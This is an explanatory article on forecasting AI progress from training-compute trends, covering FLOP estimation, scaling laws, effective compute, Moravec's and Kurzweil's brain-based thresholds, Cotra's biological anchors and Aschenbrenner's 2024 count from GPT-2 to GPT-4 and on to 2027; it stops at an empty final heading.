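# Forecasting AI by counting orders of magnitude of compute

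## What counting orders of magnitude means

Compute-based forecasting means predicting progress in artificial intelligence from the amount of computation ("compute") that developers use to train their systems. The forecaster extends the historical trend in training compute to find the year in which it would reach a level that he or she associates with some ability. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, counted tenfold increases in compute and concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI systems would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

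Part of the appeal of counting compute is that it has a common unit. The operations that went into a 1990s chess program and a chatbot are at least the same kind of thing, whereas nobody can put the two systems on one scale of intelligence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts the more prominent of them.

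### FLOP, and why the axis is logarithmic

Forecasters measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise, which differs from it as a car's speed differs from the distance it travels.

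Developers often don't publish a model's total training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of peak speed, because chips wait for memory and for each other, and Epoch assumes 30%. Multiplying days, seconds per day, peak speed and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Outsiders can also estimate a language model's compute without hardware data, by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, then by roughly six. That counts two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four more to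 work out the correction. A billion parameters and a hundred billion tokens give 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an international scientific review described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 12,000 times the compute used for ImageGPT, a range too wide to read on a linear scale. On a chart where 10^26 FLOP is one metre high, ImageGPT and nearly everything trained before it would be less than a tenth of a millimetre above zero.

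An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold change. On a logarithmic axis, every OOM has the same height, so the distance from 10^21 to 10^22 is the same as from 10^25 to 10^26. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor each year therefore forms a straight line, which a reader can extend with a ruler. The slope of the line is the growth rate in OOMs per year. Raising 10 to the power of the slope gives the yearly growth factor, so half an OOM a year means multiplying by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year. Dividing the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.301, by the slope gives the doubling time. At half an OOM a year, that is 0.301 / 0.5, or about 0.6 years, a little over seven months.

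| OOMs per year | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26x | 3 years | 2.5x |
| 0.15 | 1.4x | 2 years | 4x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 7 months | 100x |
| 0.7 | 5x | 5 months | 630x |
| 1 | 10x | 3.6 months | 10,000x |

By convention, people round 3x to half an OOM and 30x to one and a half, which is harmless. Comparing slopes can be more misleading. The first two rows show Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips, which Aschenbrenner puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. He describes AI training compute as growing close to five times as fast, which is right for the slopes at the lower end of that range. But over ten years, the slower trend produces a 10- to 30-fold increase and the faster one a 100,000-fold increase.

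The log scale also makes large errors look small. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that its figures are within a factor of 3 for the best-documented models, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023 and the baseline of the 2024 essays, is in the speculative class because Epoch had only secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. A factor of 31 is 1.5 OOMs, which looks modest on a log axis but equals three years of growth at half an OOM a year. A trend fitted through many models can still be accurate if errors of this size fall on both sides of the line, but a count of OOMs from one named model to another is affected by the errors in both estimates.

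### What "training compute" covers

A modern language model uses compute in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model. An increasingly important part of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and an automatic signal rewards correct or useful results. The third stage, inference, is running the finished model to respond to requests. The stages overlap somewhat, because a model in RL has to generate its attempts before they can be graded, so much of RL training is itself inference.

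"Training compute" normally means the sum of the first two stages. Epoch doesn't weight this sum, so one FLOP of RL counts as much as one FLOP of pretraining. This hardly mattered when European legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and authors from Google DeepMind. It matters more now that post-training accounts for a growing share of the gains, a shift that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* also reports.

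The sum leaves out a good deal of compute. Developers train small models to imitate large ones, and usually nobody counts the large model's compute towards the small one's total. They also train separate reward models to grade answers in RL, and have existing models write training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU AI Act counts such synthetic data towards a model's total, while the Biden administration's executive order, since revoked, did not, so the same model could have had a different legal training-compute figure under each. Experiments and abandoned runs are also left out, though they use a substantial amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its finding partly on estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

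The count also excludes inference, although a developer can to some extent get better answers by using more compute for inference instead of training. A trend in training compute therefore covers only part of what AI companies do with their chips, and that part can shrink or grow while total chip use continues as before.

### The scaling law

Counting orders of magnitude of compute helps forecast what AI can do only if compute is linked to performance. Forecasters rely on a link that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The researchers trained many language models of the same general design, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

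A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. These losses are then averaged over a long text.

Kaplan and colleagues found that with plenty of data, and with the model's size chosen to suit the budget, loss falls as a power of compute:

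L(C) = (K / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and K a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. Taking logarithms gives log L = α (log K − log C), which is again a straight line, now with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each OOM of compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction from any starting point on the line. This pattern held over eight OOMs of compute in the experiments. The returns are poor, since doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and halving the loss takes a millionfold increase, or six OOMs.

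Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the trend to continue forever. Language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and they calculated that their equations would contradict one another at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take an OOM. Developers have since gone about two OOMs beyond that, but they divided the compute differently between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model about five times as large on only about twice the data. Under the later "Chinchilla" scaling laws, both should rise equally, by about 3.2 times each. The broad pattern has held even though the formula changed, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasters. But Kaplan and colleagues warned that without a theory behind the fits, it is hard to know when to trust them.

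The more serious limit for forecasting is that the formula predicts only L, the error on text. It has no term for passing an exam or holding down a job, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep translating into better performance on useful language tasks. They also suggested that a smooth decline in loss might conceal abrupt changes in ability. Aschenbrenner calls it a misconception that scaling holds only for loss, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's results on coding problems followed a smooth trend over six OOMs of compute. He writes that one usually just has to find "the right log-log graph". This is a fair point against the view that test scores are unrelated to scale, but it does less to support a dated forecast. A smooth curve for coding problems doesn't show what score would mean that a model can do a researcher's job, so the forecaster has to decide that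 separately.

### Effective compute

Hardware is only half of what forecasters count. Researchers also find methods that reach the same performance with less computation, and the Chinchilla recipe is an example: by Aschenbrenner's reckoning it saved a factor of 3 or more for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. A developer who adopts it and keeps the budget the same gets the model that would otherwise have cost three times as much. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for this kind of gain, and effective compute folds it in:

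effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen baseline

Suppose a new model uses 100 times the FLOP of an old one, and its methods need a tenth as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute is 100 × 10 = 1,000 times the old model's. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), that is 2 + 1 = 3, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Counting OOMs means adding the factors' logarithms in this way instead of multiplying the factors. Two trends that each multiply effective compute by 3.2 a year each add about half an OOM a year, so together they add about one OOM a year, or four over four years. A forecaster can do the sum by hand and include further factors the same way.

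Effective compute usually describes a hypothetical training run, because researchers rarely run the old method at the larger scale to see how much compute it would need. The estimate depends on the baseline and on which test of "the same performance" one picks. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency also assumes that the two are independent, so that a saving measured on a small model holds for a large one. Aschenbrenner notes that the Chinchilla saving grows with scale, and he describes another gain, a sixfold one from assorted small changes to the standard design, as applying "at least at small scale".

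Some improvements do not fit the product. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it work through a problem step by step or giving it a web browser. He gives rough compute equivalents for some of these changes but concedes that they are hard to place on the same scale, and he leaves them out of his main graph of effective compute.

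### The 2024 essays

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian in 2021, aged nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says this was because he had sought comments from outside experts on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking. In June he published the essays, 165 pages that he says draw on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". At about the same time he founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* pointed out that he was therefore "not a disinterested party". He argues that AGI, by which he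 means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, is strikingly plausible by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five OOMs or more, into a year or less, an "intelligence explosion" that would end in systems far beyond human ability. Meanwhile, he expects companies to race towards a trillion-dollar computing cluster and American electricity production to grow by tens of percent before the end of the decade. He also expects the United States government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no startup can handle what is coming. Counting OOMs leads to the first of these claims, that AGI is plausible by 2027. The intelligence explosion is also measured in OOMs but depends on what automated researchers could achieve, the cluster depends on revenue and investment, and the government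 project is a prediction about politics.

### Four questions for any such forecast

A forecaster may count orders of magnitude of pretraining FLOP, all training FLOP, effective compute or dollars. If a forecast starts with one of these and ends with another, its first and last figures measure different quantities.

A trend line gives the year in which compute reaches a certain level. To get the year in which a machine reaches a certain ability, the forecaster must also assume how much compute that ability takes. The 2024 essays do this by analogy: the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was a certain number of OOMs and felt like the step from preschooler to bright high-school student, so another step of similar size should feel as large. The slope of the trend may be known to within a few tens of percent, but the compute an ability takes is uncertain by many OOMs, so most of the uncertainty in the date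 comes from that assumption.

What did the forecaster add that nobody had counted? Unhobbling is the obvious candidate in Aschenbrenner's case.

Forecasts of compute and of ability need separate scores, since a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. Timing also complicates scoring. In late 2026, a growth rate forecast for 2023 to 2027 can be checked against most of the period. A forecast that something will exist by the end of 2027 may already have come true, but it cannot yet have failed.

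## Forecasts dated by compute before 2024

Fifty years before the 2024 essays, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began using computing power to forecast when machines would reach human level. In the early 1970s he was trying to give a mainframe stereo vision, and found it far too slow to work in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it needed more computing power, and he tried to work out how much.

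### Moravec and the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because engineers had written programs that do roughly what the retina does. The retina seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave Moravec 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. He found support for this figure in chess. By his reckoning Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was worth 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth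 of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because he had no separate evidence for that fraction.

Moravec also needed a price to turn the threshold into a date. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his figure, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do one person's work. So he asked when $1,000 would buy 10^14 instructions a second. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. From this record he concluded that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

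They seem to have got there early. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives a figure of half a trillion calculations a second per dollar in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, which is 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. The comparison is loose, because Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer and today's cheap speed comes from chips that do a narrow range of arithmetic very fast. Still, for hardware, this is a good result from a quarter of a century away. It says less about intelligence. The AI systems of the 2020s run mostly in data centres, and their developers have had to scale up training compute, which Moravec did not estimate. (He did expect large computers to do the learning and cheap robots to get copies of the result.)

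Moravec's threshold also moved over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10^12 operations a second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) gives the same estimate. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to offer by 2020 or 2030. For the 1998 figure he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Between the last two forecasts the requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, which made the target two OOMs harder. But the cost of computing had started to fall faster, and the date stayed at about 2030.

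### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, used the same method with a higher threshold of 10^16 calculations a second, which he thought was enough to reproduce the function of every region of the brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that much compute by around 2020 (The Kurzweil Library, *Long Live AI*, 2005). He forecast software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell them from people in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

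Kurzweil dated the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, to 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the further calculation behind this date. Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains together at 10^26 calculations a second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computers, so each year's new machines would equal all of humanity's brains (10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26). He judged that this was not yet a profound enough change, so he chose the point when one year's machines would have a billion times that capacity, in the mid-2040s. That multiple, which accounts for nine OOMs of the threshold, was Kurzweil's judgement, and AI Impacts could not see why it was the right one.

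The hardware came late by Kurzweil's own count, since 5 × 10^14 is a factor of 20 short of what he expected for 2020. He had also missed in the early 1990s, when he predicted in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that a "personal neural computer" would match the brain in 2012. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he put the requirement at about a trillion calculations a second. If he meant per dollar, as on his price chart, that is 10^15 for $1,000, one OOM below the 2005 threshold. His date was still 2029.

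That forecast has three years left. Language models already hold fluent conversations, so he may well be right about the Turing test. But those models learned from text, while he based the software date on brain scanning, which he expected to improve until researchers understood every region of the brain and could copy its principles.

### Moving a threshold by two orders of magnitude

The threshold Kurzweil gave in 2005, 10^16 instructions a second, is two OOMs higher than the 10^14 Moravec gave in 1998. Using Kurzweil's threshold in Moravec's forecast moves the date from 2024 to 2034. This calculation assumes that $1,000 bought 5 × 10^8 instructions a second in 1998, the power Moravec says individual AI programs had by then, though it probably bought less. Reaching 10^14 takes a 200,000-fold increase, which is 17.6 doublings of 18 months each, or 26 years. Reaching 10^16 takes 24.3 doublings,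 or 36 years.

| Threshold, operations per second for $1,000 | Doubling every 24 months | Every 18 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (Moravec, 1970s) | 2020 | 2014 | 2009 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2033 | 2024 | 2016 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2047 | 2034 | 2022 |

Raising the threshold by two OOMs adds 6.6 doublings wherever the forecaster starts, which delays the forecast date by 13 years at the slowest growth rate in the table and by under seven at the fastest. The choice of growth rate matters at least as much, since it moves the date for 10^14 by 17 years. This is why Kurzweil could set a threshold a hundred times higher than Moravec's and still forecast an earlier year. The shift in the date equals the change in the threshold, in OOMs, divided by the trend's growth in OOMs per year. At one OOM a year, an error of two OOMs in the threshold shifts the date by only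 two years, provided the trend lasts that long.

### "AI and Compute" and the bill

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a machine would have to run, but by 2018 researchers had begun to count the compute used to train models. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated this for the largest known training runs since 2012, in units of 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The compute in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months, slightly more than one OOM a year. Between AlexNet, the image classifier that popularised deep learning in 2012, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, it rose 300,000-fold, compared with sevenfold if it had doubled every two years.

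OpenAI did not specify a threshold or a year. Its researchers focused on compute partly because it is easier to measure than algorithms or data, and they acknowledged that using a lot of compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. They advised preparing for systems far more capable than existing ones for as long as the trend continued.

Within two months, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) argued more fully that the growth could not last, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and engineers struggled to spread one training run over ever more processors. They suspected that growth had already begun to slow, and their figures support this.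 One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of AlexNet, only double the multiple for AlphaGo Zero about two and a half years earlier. With a 3.4-month doubling time, the multiple would have grown several hundredfold.

They were right that the pace could not last. Had it continued, the largest runs would have used around 10^31 FLOP in 2025, but the actual figure was nearer 10^26. Compute for the largest runs still grew about fourfold a year, from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^26 in 2025, and companies were willing to pay for it, though according to CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI*, demand for the largest models appears to be slowing.

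### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra combined the two approaches, taking her threshold from the brain and counting training compute. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, was about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about what her colleague Holden Karnofsky called, on his blog Cold Takes, a "qualitatively different future". According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she treated compute as a key bottleneck. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that many, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

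She estimated the compute requirement by weighting several "anchors". The main ones multiply the compute of a human brain by the amount of practice that training would involve, which depends on whether one training example covers a few seconds of behaviour, some hours or weeks, or several years. Another anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. She gave a tenth of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The typical requirement was roughly twelve OOMs above the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about 10^23 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her dates as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she brought her own median forward to 2040.

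None of these dates has arrived, but some of the inputs can be checked. Scott Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured gain was threefold.

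Her main source for that input was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's 2012 result, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an OOM between hard tasks and easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

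Twelve OOMs take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year (0.56 OOMs) and under 12 years at 10.7-fold (1.03 OOMs). Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure implies because she expected spending growth to slow. When Crox put the observed rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander is encouraged that this matches what people in the field now expect, but agreement between two forecasts doesn't show that either is right. The original forecast's narrow spread is harder to excuse, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research traced this overconfidence to Cotra's use of single values instead of ranges for the growth rates.

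### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo worked through Cotra's spreadsheet and found that he disagreed with her mostly about the training requirement. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed a way to argue about that requirement without using biology. He imagines that computers magically become 12 OOMs faster in 2016. OpenAI then makes GPT-3 with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, and DeepMind does the same with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. He asks what people could build in this world with the ideas of 2020, and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative.

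An answer to the hypothetical implies dates once it is combined with a growth rate for compute. Suppose a reader says 80% and spreads it evenly over the twelve OOMs, so that each carries 6.7%. At 1.03 OOMs a year, effective compute has grown by about six OOMs in the six years since 2020, which implies about a 41% chance that transformative AI would have appeared by now. At Cotra's rate the chance would be 22%. If nothing transformative has appeared by the end of those six OOMs, the reader should lower the 80% to about 66%. The even spread is also a choice, and someone who expects the scaling laws to break down along the way will put much less than 80% on the whole range. Kokotajlo later accepted that they might break down.

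### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the entire line of work was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", argues against the method through a dialogue with imaginary versions of the forecasters.

The compute that a task needs depends on the method. A count of the brain's operations tells us what one evolved design uses, and a machine built on other principles could need far more or far less. Someone who knew how to build AGI could work out how much compute it needs, but until then nobody can, however carefully they study neurons. Yudkowsky says Cotra's proposal would take some ten trillion times the computation of the single brain that earlier forecasters used as their anchor. If forecasters can get thresholds 13 OOMs apart from the same brain, most of the answer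 comes from their other assumptions. He also expected the estimates to be too high, because researchers who are a trillionfold short of compute will look for a method that needs less, and by the 2050s they would probably have found one.

His historical evidence is weaker than his argument. The dialogue opens with Moravec forecasting, in a 1988 book, that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec remembers the book's date as 2020 or 2030, for a $10,000 computer. Both dates may come from the same forecast, applied to machines at different prices.

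Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still defended it. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method limits how late transformative AI is likely to be. If a wasteful approach would succeed with 10^35 FLOP, a cleverer one can only bring the date forward. This seems right, but it means that the median of 2052 is no longer a best guess. The argument also assumes that the wasteful approach would succeed at all, which is what Kokotajlo was asking.

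Five years later, in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges the dispute roughly a draw. No new paradigm had replaced the scaling of deep learning by early 2026, and the scaling laws had mostly held, which favours Cotra. The anchors that Yudkowsky distrusted also mattered less than expected, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the anchor based on the brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the output. Alexander allows that this may have been luck. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s either way, because deep learning would succeed early or somebody would find something better, and expectations have moved towards his view. His central claim, that nobody can know in advance how much compute AGI requires, remains untested, since the evidence so far is about how fast compute grew.

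### From the brain to GPT-4

By 2024 the best-known forecasts no longer used neurons as a reference point. In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, projected that effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used to train GPT-4, funded entirely by private companies. Aschenbrenner's essays, which also used GPT-4 as their baseline, followed in June.

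An earlier AI model is in some ways a much better yardstick than a brain. Forecasters can use it without converting a retina into instructions per second, and anyone can test what it does. But it doesn't give them a fixed target, as the brain does. However badly Moravec measured the brain, he knew that a system with its computing power could be as intelligent as a person, because the brain is such a system. Nobody in 2024 had seen a system six OOMs above GPT-4, so forecasters who measured from GPT-4 had to guess what such a system could do from a handful of earlier models.

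## The 2024 tally: from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and on to 2027

Aschenbrenner estimated how many OOMs of effective compute separated GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from GPT-4, released in 2023. He then estimated how many more OOMs developers would add by the end of 2027, and concluded that this increase would be about as large as the first. Both estimates combine growth in physical training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency, and exclude unhobbling.

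### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

He took training compute from Epoch AI's public estimates, which were about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. The upper figure matches the estimates, but 8 × 10^24 is only 2,000 times 4 × 10^21, so the lower figure should be 3.3 OOMs. The error is small compared with the uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute.

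He had less evidence about efficiency because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He assumed that efficiency improves by 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 2 OOMs over the four years between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4. But GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI has said that it finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. On that view, only about two years of improvements separate GPT-2 and GPT-4, which gives 1 OOM. Adding these 1 to 2 OOMs of efficiency to the 3.5 to 4 OOMs of compute gives his total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

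Aschenbrenner checked his estimate against prices. OpenAI charged about as much per token for GPT-4 at its launch as it had for GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a model's parameters grow by half as many OOMs as its effective compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters. If the price stayed flat, better methods must have offset the extra parameters, so about half of the OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from algorithms. The efficiency gain would then be roughly 1.5 to 2 OOMs, in the upper half of his range. He calls the calculation very naive, since a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

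### From GPT-4 to the end of 2027

He thinks 2 more OOMs of physical compute are very likely, which would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and that 3 are plausible, at over $100 billion. He expects efficiency gains to add 1 to 3 OOMs. Continuing the old trend for four years would give 2, and another breakthrough like the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could add a third, since he values the Transformer at very roughly tenfold. He sees a shortage of text as the main threat. Developers had already trained on much of the internet, and he thought there was a "very real chance" that progress would stall, though he expected them to find ways for models to learn more from less data.

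| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (not in the total) | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent like a remote colleague |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. He illustrates this by supposing that GPT-4 took three months to train. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a leading developer in 2027 could train a model of the same quality in about a minute or, more realistically, roughly a thousand of them in a day.

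The columns add up correctly, but the two periods differ more than their totals suggest. Physical compute grew by 3.3 to 4 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 0.8 to 1 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner expects 2 to 3 OOMs from GPT-4 to 2027, or 0.5 to 0.75 a year. The difference comes mostly from the step between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a data centre and compute rose by almost 2 OOMs in a year. Aschenbrenner calls this an unusual overhang and does not expect a repeat. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew by 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs a year, which fits the long-run trend he extends.

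His compute projection is therefore reasonable, but he compares it with a period that included a one-off gain. At half an OOM a year each, compute and efficiency add 4 OOMs in four years, which is less than his lowest figure for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The next step is as large as the last only if it falls in the upper half of his forecast. To match the middle of the earlier range, 5.25 OOMs, developers would need all 3 OOMs of compute and slightly more efficiency than his best guess.

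His best guess of about 5 raises the same question, because his own trends give 4. Taking the middle of his range for compute brings the sum to 4.5, which he may have rounded up. Part of the gap may also come from the dates. He writes of four years, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four and three-quarter years before the end of 2027. At one OOM a year, that gives 4.75. So 5 OOMs by the end of 2027 is roughly on trend, but only if the second step takes most of a year longer than the first.

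### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it in each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found a 44-fold improvement over seven years, the figure Cotra later relied on. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

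In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model to separate the contributions of compute, data and algorithms to progress in classifying images. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, which is 0.40 OOMs a year. This estimate is Aschenbrenner's main evidence, and he rounds it up to 0.5. Epoch AI also gives 0.4 for this research in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The rounding adds about 0.4 OOMs over four years, much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, or 0.90 to 0.14 OOMs a year.

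For language, Aschenbrenner cites Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law in which loss depends on a model's number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

They fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the data. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model counts as having more parameters and more training text than it really had. The fitted growth rates are the ones that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

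The estimate was that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or 0.43 OOMs a year, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over four years this comes to 1.7 OOMs, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.2. Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3 is almost the same, so it covers the uncertainty about the past rate but doesn't allow for a change in that rate after 2023.

The interval is wide partly because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Data from before 2017 are sparse, and researchers prepared the test texts in different ways. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every developer at a given date has equally good methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimates substantially in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch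 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author had made the same assumption in an earlier paper. Simpler methods are no more reliable, and drawing a line through the few models that reach the same score with less and less compute has produced estimates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They cautioned that their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold, and that the extrapolation ignores the possibility that some methods help only at large scale. Later researchers have emphasized that possibility.

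### What later research found

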